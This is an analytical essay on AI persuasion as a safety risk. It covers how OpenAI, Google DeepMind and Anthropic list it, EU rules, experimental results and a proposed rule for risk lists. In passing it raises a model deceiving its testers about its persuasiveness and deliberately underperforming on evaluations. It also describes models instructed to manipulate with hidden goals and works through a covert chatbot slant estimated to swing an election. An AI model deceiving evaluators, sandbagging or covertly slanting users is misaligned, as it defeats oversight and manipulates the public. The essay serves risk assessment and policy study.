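Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had considered the persuasion entry one of the best features of OpenAI's first framework, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked one. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society. But he argues that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with advance warning, and he doesn't think OpenAI should leave High-level persuasion to society either.

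He seems to be right about the measures OpenAI named. A record of origin can show that a video came from an AI model, but a person talking to ChatGPT already knows the replies come from one.

Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation for the removal, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He grants that the requirement makes some sense, because there is less need to prepare for a harm that people can deal with once it starts. But he objects that persuasion can prevent people from dealing with it, because those whom a model has persuaded may not want to stop it, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince its testers that it was not very persuasive.

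This argument is strongest for a model that can persuade nearly everyone who talks to it. In an ordinary influence operation, many people who remain unconvinced can still respond, including journalists, rival politicians and OpenAI's own investigators. Mowshowitz thinks the problem begins well below the Critical level but doesn't say where. That uncertainty is a reason to keep measuring, and he similarly writes that a company should track risks long before they become problems.

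Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because the models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. He gave no evidence for this, but the company did have an incentive. Under the 2023 rules, it could not sell a model rated High for persuasion until safeguards had brought the rating down to Medium. That could be difficult, because the skills that make a model persuasive also make it a good writer.

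Courtney Radsch, a researcher affiliated with Brookings and other think tanks, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion might be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, or people under authoritarian governments. A test on typical adults could easily miss this added danger. Her objection also applies to the severity floor, which is measured in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage and has no obvious place for the loss of political freedom.

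Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems seemed to be getting closer to them. For persuasion, OpenAI's published results offer only mixed support for this concern. o1 was no better than GPT-4o at writing persuasive political messages, though it was better at tricking another model into saying the code word. Still, removing the entry ended the regular ratings that could have shown whether later models were getting closer to High.

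### The best case for OpenAI

An AI safety researcher not affiliated with OpenAI, speaking anonymously, told Goldman and Kahn that it seemed reasonable to handle disinformation and other malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release, and is more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack.

Whether a message works depends on who hears it, from whom and how often, so a test before release can't reproduce a campaign that lasts for months. Investigators who watch real accounts can see the campaign itself. Persuasion, unlike a nerve agent, is also often useful. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and a model that was bad at persuasion would probably be bad at that too. Restricting what people do with a persuasive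 model therefore makes more sense than making the model less persuasive.

This is a good argument for using policy and monitoring as the main safeguards, but a weaker one for leaving persuasion off the list, because a company can list a capability and still rely on those safeguards. OpenAI had been doing so. After deep research was rated Medium in all four categories, the company strengthened its safeguards, listing measures that included monitoring for persuasion risks and more investigations of suspected influence operations. It also trained the model to refuse some political persuasion tasks.

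When US regulators took a solvent off the air-pollutant list, they could leave its contribution to ozone to a separate programme with its own legal powers. OpenAI's misuse investigators can act against people who break the rules, but the company named no team that could withhold a model for being too persuasive, and no level of persuasiveness at which a model would have to be withheld. The investigators can also act only on the campaigns they detect, after the audience has seen at least some of the messages.

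Persuasion is difficult to test, which was a fair reason to take it off the main list for a while. The watch list would have suited it well, since OpenAI had said in February that it was rethinking how to assess persuasion.

### Google's entry and Anthropic's omission

On September 22, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The entry covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur over the course of interactions with the model and reasonably be expected to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

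Google's entry is much narrower than OpenAI's 2023 entry. A chatbot that talks customers into an overpriced phone contract would not qualify, however persuasive it was, because the harm is too small. The phrase about interactions also fits a chatbot that persuades its own user better than it fits a model that writes thousands of posts for strangers. OpenAI's entry clearly covered both. Read literally, Google's entry might not cover mass-produced political posts.

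Google's definition is less strict in another respect, because it counts expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The harm therefore need not be certain. If manipulation raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, it would add $10 billion of expected harm. Google gives no figure for "severe", so there is no way to tell whether that would qualify.

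Google DeepMind said the entry builds on its research into how generative AI manipulates people and how to evaluate this, and that it would keep investing in measurement. Version 3.1 of the framework still labels the capability level for harmful manipulation "exploratory". A model reaches that level when it is manipulative enough to produce changes of the kind and scale in the definition. A threshold this vague will be hard to apply, but it gives Google's evaluators something to test against. Google and OpenAI both considered the science immature, but only Google took that as a reason to list the risk and study it.

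Anthropic has never had a threshold for persuasion. Version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said that the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in Anthropic's commitments. Version 3, which replaced it in February 2026, still sets no threshold. The reason given in version 2 at least doesn't imply that the danger is small. But Anthropic didn't say what it would need to learn before making a commitment, so outsiders can't tell whether later research is enough.

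### The return through EU law

When OpenAI dropped persuasion, Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Goldman and Kahn that the company might now treat it as a matter for society and regulators. EU regulators were already working on the subject in the draft Code of Practice. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest version had made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The final Code, published that July, names harmful manipulation as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

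OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed on May 28, 2026, thirteen months after the removal. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy the Code and California's law. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so the framework's entry on manipulation must come from the Code. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that framework still omits persuasion.

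OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. The Code's definition is broader because it covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. A model that misled a single finance minister would clearly fit the Code's definition, but would fit less clearly with OpenAI's examples, which are all campaigns.

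OpenAI treats this entry differently from the other three:

| Risk | Does OpenAI estimate severity and probability? | Tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Three |
| CBRN | Yes | Three, the upper two for biological and chemical threats |
| Loss of control | Yes | Three, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | No | None |

OpenAI says its approach is exploratory because harmful manipulation is such a new area of systemic risk. It is strange to call the risk new when OpenAI had published four levels for it in December 2023. Those levels had serious faults, but OpenAI could have revised them. An exploratory approach does not rule out tiers, either. OpenAI says its tiers for loss of control, apart from those related to self-improvement, are exploratory and may change substantially, yet it still describes three and gives examples of each.

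OpenAI also argues that measures such as post-release monitoring may address manipulation better than pre-release tests. That may well be true, but tiers don't have to depend on pre-release tests. OpenAI could, for instance, define them by the size and success of the influence operations its investigators find, and say what it would do at each tier.

The published framework is a summary of a fuller document that OpenAI maintains under the Code, so the company may have worked out more than it has made public. Because of the law, harmful manipulation is on a list that OpenAI can't shorten by itself, and a regulator can ask how the company assesses the risk. But OpenAI has still not published a level of manipulation at which it would delay a release. It did not mention persuasion when it announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

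## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Soon after OpenAI stopped rating its models for persuasion in 2025, outside researchers published very large tests of their own. They found that a chatbot can change people's minds in a few minutes, and that the best models now do this better than expert humans. But researchers usually pay participants to listen, which makes persuasion much easier than in ordinary life.

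### How researchers measure a change of mind

In most of these experiments, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign some of them to a chatbot that argues for the statement, and others to a control group, which often chats with an AI about something unrelated. Then everyone rates the statement again. If the first group ends up 10 points higher on average than the control group, the conversation had an effect of 10 points.

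Very different changes in opinion can produce the same average shift. Suppose 100 people each rate their support for a policy at 30 out of 100. If all of them move to 40, the average rises by 10 points but everyone still opposes the policy. If 20 of them move to 80 and the rest don't change, the average also rises by 10 points, but 20 people now support the policy. Some researchers therefore report how many people switched sides as well as the average shift.

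Even participants who switch their view will only vote on it if they still hold it on election day, care about it more than about other issues, and turn out. Answering a survey also carries no expense or risk, whereas a payment costs money and a crime can lead to prison. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, making this one of the largest studies of its kind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the average effect at around 10 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message.

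In one study, extra training for persuasion made chatbots as much as 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them as much as 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the listener made less difference. A developer that tests only the standard version of a model could therefore underestimate how persuasive someone else could make it with further training.

The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 of the models' claims.

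Experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest that AI persuades mainly through facts and arguments. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of a chatbot on people who believed a conspiracy theory. A version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did much worse than the others. A version that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, still reduced belief by 11.6 points.

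AI models can persuade people with false claims as well as true ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 3,996 Americans talked with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

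Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to AI persuasion. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that tailored messages or interaction with an AI persuaded people much more than a single generic message. If that is right, a propagandist might get most of the persuasive effect by using AI to write ordinary posts, which reach people more easily than a chatbot does.

### AI against expert persuaders

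*Levers* mainly compared chatbots with each other and with written messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with skilled persuaders. Participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals, then had a text conversation with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

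The human experts had strong reasons to try hard. The best could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and received pay for research beforehand. AI still moved people by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
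| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also persuaded more people to switch sides. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

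The most likely explanation for the AI's advantage is speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive.

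This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, which found no detectable loss of persuasiveness when a chatbot's messages were roughly half as long. But that shortened chatbot still made two-thirds as many claims as the full version, while the slowed-down AI made only one-third as many. The smaller cut in claims may have made the chatbot less persuasive, but by too little to detect.

Participants were bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. So whoever builds or runs the model is largely responsible for making sure its arguments are true.

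All the conversations were in text and between strangers, so the experiment is weaker evidence about persuasion in person or by someone the listener knows. A doctor or a friend might be more persuasive than a champion debater.

### Conversations with voters

Chatbots can shift opinions about candidates, which are usually harder to change than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the researchers repeated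 the experiment before elections in 2025.

PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that people with strong party loyalties also shifted their views. But a Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for Trump. An advertisement can also reach millions of people who would never agree to discuss a candidate with a chatbot.

Newer models may have a larger advantage over advertisements than older ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so results from one company's model may not hold for another's.

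In all these studies the chatbot argued openly for one side. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a biased assistant. For eight weeks, 3,160 people were randomly assigned to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

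| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. By the first measure, one open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

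The result is reassuring about one kind of hidden bias, but it combines how persuasive the chatbot was when the policy came up with how often that happened. A company that wanted to influence its users could have its chatbot raise the policy unprompted, though users would be more likely to notice.

Chatbots seem less persuasive when nobody has told them to take sides. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when instructed to argue for a side, but the same models had no detectable effect when they only gave information. This suggests that the person writing the instructions matters more than any political leaning the model already has.

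### Signatures and donations

Two sets of experiments measured people's actions as well as their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. The paper's two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, and the control group again chatted about a neutral topic.

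A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

The chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (correlation of 0.05). Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures (16.2 points). The most effective strategy for getting signatures let the model choose among all the techniques (23.7 points).

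Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model that is good at getting sympathisers to act. This would matter if someone wanted to use a chatbot to mobilise extremists, although signing a petition is very different from committing violence.

The study of expert persuaders also compared how well an AI and professional canvassers raised money for charity. Participants talked to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

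These are real actions, but the stakes were low. The money was a bonus that participants had only just received, and the cause was a respected charity. Nobody can ethically run the most relevant experiment, which would test whether a chatbot can persuade people to hand over their savings or commit a crime.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Most persuasion experiments don't distinguish honest argument from manipulation. Google DeepMind, which lists harmful manipulation in its safety framework, tried to measure manipulation separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and food supplements.

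One group of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model with the same kind of goal, but its instructions did not mention those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group had no chatbot and read a set of cards that also favoured one side. Comparing the AI with these cards is a harder test than comparing it with a neutral chat, because the AI has to do better than one-sided written arguments.

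The researchers measured how often the model attempts manipulation (*propensity*) and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (*efficacy*). To measure propensity, they used another AI to check the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions.

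These percentages depend on the accuracy of the AI that did the counting. It was correct on about 95% of a set of fairly clear examples, but agreed with human judges on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult.

One version used manipulative tactics over three times as often as the other, but the two differed little on many of the outcomes. People were more likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it disparaged other groups, and less likely to in those where it appealed to fear or guilt. A model might appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't prove that guilt backfires.

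The AI's effectiveness also depended on the subject and the country. It did best on investments and worst on supplements, where one version was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. An English-language test on American volunteers could therefore be misleading about the risk elsewhere.

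Participants had two chances to act in each subject. The AI had a significantly larger effect than the cards in only two of these six tests. It got more people to sign petitions and to invest their own bonus, but not to donate to a political cause, pay for a supplement or ask for professional advice.

DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) warns that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The studies also left out an important use of AI, writing manipulative material for people to spread through other channels.

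### Influence operations and election campaigns

If AI persuasion works as well in the world as in experiments, we would expect people to use it, and covert influence operations do use AI. In May 2024 OpenAI described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-level scale of reach, meaning they had hardly spread beyond their own accounts. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social media. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

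These reports cover only the operations a company caught. They miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, and successful operations may be harder to catch than clumsy ones. They also measure reach by views and replies, which aren't evidence that anyone's opinion changed. The operation Anthropic found seemed to aim for long-term engagement rather than viral posts, so a count of viral posts would be a poor measure of its success.

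Researchers have secretly tested AI persuasion on the public at least once. A University of Zurich team used AI accounts to post comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum that OpenAI once used as a source of test material. The experiment became public in April 2025. The team's draft reported that its comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The forum's moderators objected that nobody had consented, and the team decided not to publish. The test was more realistic than a paid survey because users did not know they were talking to an AI, but everyone on that forum has asked to hear opposing arguments.

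CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns in the US midterm elections also experimented with AI text messages to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. This is a good argument against the most dramatic predictions, because somebody would probably have noticed if chatbots could shift whole populations by 10 or 20 points.

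The absence of detected effects is weaker evidence against smaller effects, because they are harder to detect. Researchers would need about 40,000 voters in each of two randomly assigned groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1 percentage point in an evenly split vote. Campaigns rarely run trials that large, and covert operations don't publish any they run.

### Harm in long conversations

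Some of the worst reported harm to individuals comes from conversations in which nobody set out to persuade anyone. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility, though it had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. Other families have brought similar cases, and journalists have described users who developed delusions while a chatbot agreed with them.

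Such cases can show exactly what a chatbot wrote, which researchers usually can't see in private conversations. But lawyers and journalists select the most troubling cases, and a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't measure how many people the chatbot harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

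Users may not recognise harmful persuasion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people gave higher ratings to conversations that could move them towards false beliefs, or towards actions at odds with their own values, than to ordinary helpful ones. A company that trains its models on user ratings could unintentionally make such conversations more common.

The large persuasion experiments provide little evidence about serious harm to a small number of vulnerable people. Most of their conversations lasted less than 15 minutes, and they measured average effects on ordinary adults. If a chatbot seriously harmed one person in 10,000, an experiment with 5,000 participants would probably include nobody who was harmed.

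### From one conversation to a whole population

The experiments leave little doubt that current models can change people's opinions in text conversations, that they do it better than the experts who have competed against them, and that they can get people to take small actions. It is much harder to estimate how much harm this could do across a country.

The first obstacles to AI persuasion are reaching people and getting their attention. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI. If an open conversation moves support by 21 percentage points among those who have one, it would move support across the whole group by only about 0.2 points.

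On these figures, hidden persuasion could have a larger total effect. The stealth chatbot moved its users by only 1 point, but they didn't have to agree to a debate. If everyone used a chatbot like that, the total effect would be about five times as large. This comparison is rough because the numbers come from different studies, but it suggests that a company or government that controls a popular chatbot may have more influence than a campaign that has to find willing listeners. A one-point shift can matter in a close election such as 2016, when Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a percentage point each.

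The cost of getting people's attention also limits how much campaigns can save by using AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both reaching voters and persuading them. According to Simon, it puts the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign persuading 10,000 voters would therefore save $250,000 to $520,000 out of $1 million. This saving is useful, but the cost remains well above the near-zero level that OpenAI worried about in 2023. More persuasive models would reduce the cost further, though they wouldn't make voters any easier to reach.

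Voters may also resent an AI's attempt to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to imagine that a human campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them. Respondents judged outreach more harshly if it came from an AI, and also if its purpose was to persuade.

In most of the experiments, participants heard only one side, whereas real voters also hear from opponents, friends and the news. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to correct Americans' misconceptions about economic policy if they had first read a warning that it was politically biased. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a later correction reversed the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory. But a warning about bias can weaken true arguments as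 well as false ones, and a correction works only on people who see it.

Rival campaigns are less likely to cancel each other out if one side has a better model, or if the company that supplies both sides decides which positions its models will argue for.

Effects also fade. In *Levers*, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained after a month. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Some of the change in opinion does seem to last, though, because an effect that kept shrinking by 60% every month would be practically gone after ten months.

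How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on the harm. A scammer needs the victim to believe the story only until they have paid, and a campaign can hold its conversations in the last week before an election. A lasting change in a country's politics would probably take repeated persuasion. The eight-week experiment is the best evidence so far on repeated persuasion, but it covered a single policy, and its chatbot argued only when the subject came up.

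## A rule for listing, applied to persuasion

No developer or regulator uses the rule proposed here, but most of its parts are already in use on some list, usually a list of chemicals. The rule is meant for both company and official lists.

| Decision | What the list-maker must do |
|---|---|
| Add to the main list | Set out a causal path from the capability to a harm above a stated severity floor, including what AI adds to existing means. The evidence must be at least "probable", or "possible" if the harm could be far above the floor and nobody could limit it once it began |
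| Add to the watch list | Show that the harm would exceed the floor, even if the evidence is weaker or nobody can measure the capability yet |
| Keep | Review the entry by a published date, and state in advance which finding would change it |
| Remove | Name the ground, produce evidence at least as strong as adding the entry would take, publish the reasons, and show that whatever takes over the risk works |

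The rule uses the grades proposed earlier for AI evidence. "Probable" requires strong capability tests and at least limited evidence from trials or incidents, while "possible" requires only one of the two.

The bar is lower for uncontrollable harm because failing to list a real danger can do much more damage than listing a false one. If safeguards would avert 10,000 times as much harm as they cost, they are worth having even if the danger has only slightly more than a 0.01% chance of being real. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, similarly recommends capability tests and thresholds before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and long-term monitoring where harm builds up gradually.

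A watch list is useful only if somebody works on it. Each candidate needs a named person in charge, a simple test run on every major model, and a date for the next decision. OpenAI promises to review its Research Categories "periodically", which could mean any interval.

For individual models, OpenAI already does much of what the rule would require for list entries. When it accepts a model's remaining risk under its Frontier Governance Framework, it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. Every six months it decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It also promises to publish its reasons for any material change to the framework within 30 days.

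The Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's main list, has no such deadline. Other companies have done worse. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They also found that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

### Where the chemical analogy is weak

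A finding about AI can go out of date within months, whereas benzene is as toxic now as it was in 1980. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. That August they began a benchmark of newer models, and in 2026 they reported that these chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisements. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had rated its earlier models High or lower, but it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

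A reasonable schedule would be to review the listing once a year, and sooner if the developer trains a substantially stronger model. A negative result should count towards removal only if the testers have ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model.

A second difference is that most chemical exposure is accidental, whereas people who want to misuse AI look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers and four developers, three of which stop 99% of attempts while the fourth stops half. If the attackers spread themselves evenly, about 130 succeed. If they all go to the weakest developer, 500 succeed.

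An estimate of exposure should assume that attackers go wherever misuse is easiest. Low misuse of a listed capability is poor evidence for removing it from the list, because the safeguards may be keeping misuse low. Announcing a removal shows attackers where to try next, so the developer should keep some monitoring afterwards.

Benefits also complicate listing. Manufacturers can often replace a useful but dangerous solvent with a safer one, but developers can rarely separate the harmful part of a capability from the useful part. For example, attackers and defenders use the same skill to find software flaws. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. It could also leave people better informed if the claims are accurate. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders,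 and others were far less accurate.

Under the rule, these benefits affect how the list-maker words an entry and which safeguards follow from it, but not whether the capability is dangerous enough to list. An entry should describe the harmful use as narrowly as possible, so that it burdens the useful ones less. Google has moved in this direction. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the company sharpened the definitions of its capability levels to pick out the threats that need the strictest controls, and that it applies ordinary protections before a model reaches those levels.

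The last difference is that IARC can classify a mixture such as tobacco smoke as a single agent, because its ingredients reach people together, while AI capabilities combine differently in every product. The World Internet Conference report stresses that the risk depends on a model's tools and on how people organise the systems around it.

Suppose a break-in requires both a technical exploit and a tricked employee, each with a 10% chance of success without AI, so the overall chance is 1%. If AI raises the chance of one step to 50%, the overall chance rises to 5%. If it raises both to 50%, the overall chance rises to 25%. An assessor who looked at hacking and persuasion separately would find a rise of 4 percentage points each time and miss most of the combined rise of 24 points. The causal path in the rule can therefore include several capabilities. Before removing an entry, the list-maker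 also has to check whether the threat model for any other entry depends on it.

### Whether removal should be harder than addition

The case for making removal harder is that the developer who decides to remove a capability bears little of the harm from a mistake and may not notice the mistake once testing stops. Models also improve, so a removal that was correct when it was made can be wrong six months later.

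Entries that are easy to add and hard to remove pile up. If a list-maker adds one needless entry a year and has a 10% chance each year of removing any given one, the list will eventually carry about ten of them. If the chance is 50%, it will carry about two. Any of them could cause delays like OpenAI's. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for about two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

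A strict test for removal can also discourage speculative additions. If removal had required proof of safety, saccharin would have stayed on the American list of carcinogens.

Both arguments have merit, so the rule requires the evidence for removing a capability to be at least as strong as the evidence for adding one, and it makes removal harder mainly through procedure. The list-maker has to publish its reasons and show that something other than the listing controls the risk. If a company keeps its own list, an independent reviewer should check the decision before it takes effect.

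Moving a capability from the main list to the watch list can be easier than removing it entirely, because testing continues and the list-maker can promote it again. The list-maker only has to name the ground for demotion and explain why the capability no longer meets the conditions for the main list. Taking it off the watch list as well requires the full test for removal.

### From a chatbot to an election result

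OpenAI's 2023 entry covered all persuasion, including a good charity appeal. The narrower capability considered here is harmful manipulation, and the first causal path to examine is through an election. In this scenario, the owner of a popular chatbot, or someone who has gained control of it, secretly slants its answers towards one candidate. Users' opinions shift slightly, enough of the shift lasts until they vote, and the result changes.

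In a hypothetical national election, 5 million people vote and the winner leads by 20,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. Each voter who switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes, so just over 10,000 switches would reverse the result.

For the covert version, assume that 1.5 million of the voters regularly use the slanted chatbot. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion moved support for a policy by 1 percentage point. An effect of the same size on voting would change 15,000 votes.

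For the open version, a campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried this with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. If all 5 million voters saw such an advertisement, about 44,000 would have a conversation. An open conversation has a 21-point effect, so about 9,200 of them would change their minds.

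About 40% of a conversation's persuasive effect remained after a month in one experiment, and 14% remained after five to ten months in another.

| | Covert slant | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,500,000 | 44,000 |
| Shift in support | 1 point | 21 points |
| Minds changed if persuasion continues until the vote | 15,000 | 9,200 |
| If it stops a month earlier (40% persists) | 6,000 | 3,700 |
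| If it stops five to ten months earlier (14% persists) | 2,100 | 1,300 |
| Needed to reverse the result | 10,001 | 10,001 |

Only the covert chatbot reverses the result, and only if it keeps running until election day. Its effect on each person is much smaller than the open campaign's, but it reaches 34 times as many people. The open campaign falls slightly short even if every voter sees the advertisement. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, 44,000 conversations would cost roughly $160,000, so money is not the limiting factor.

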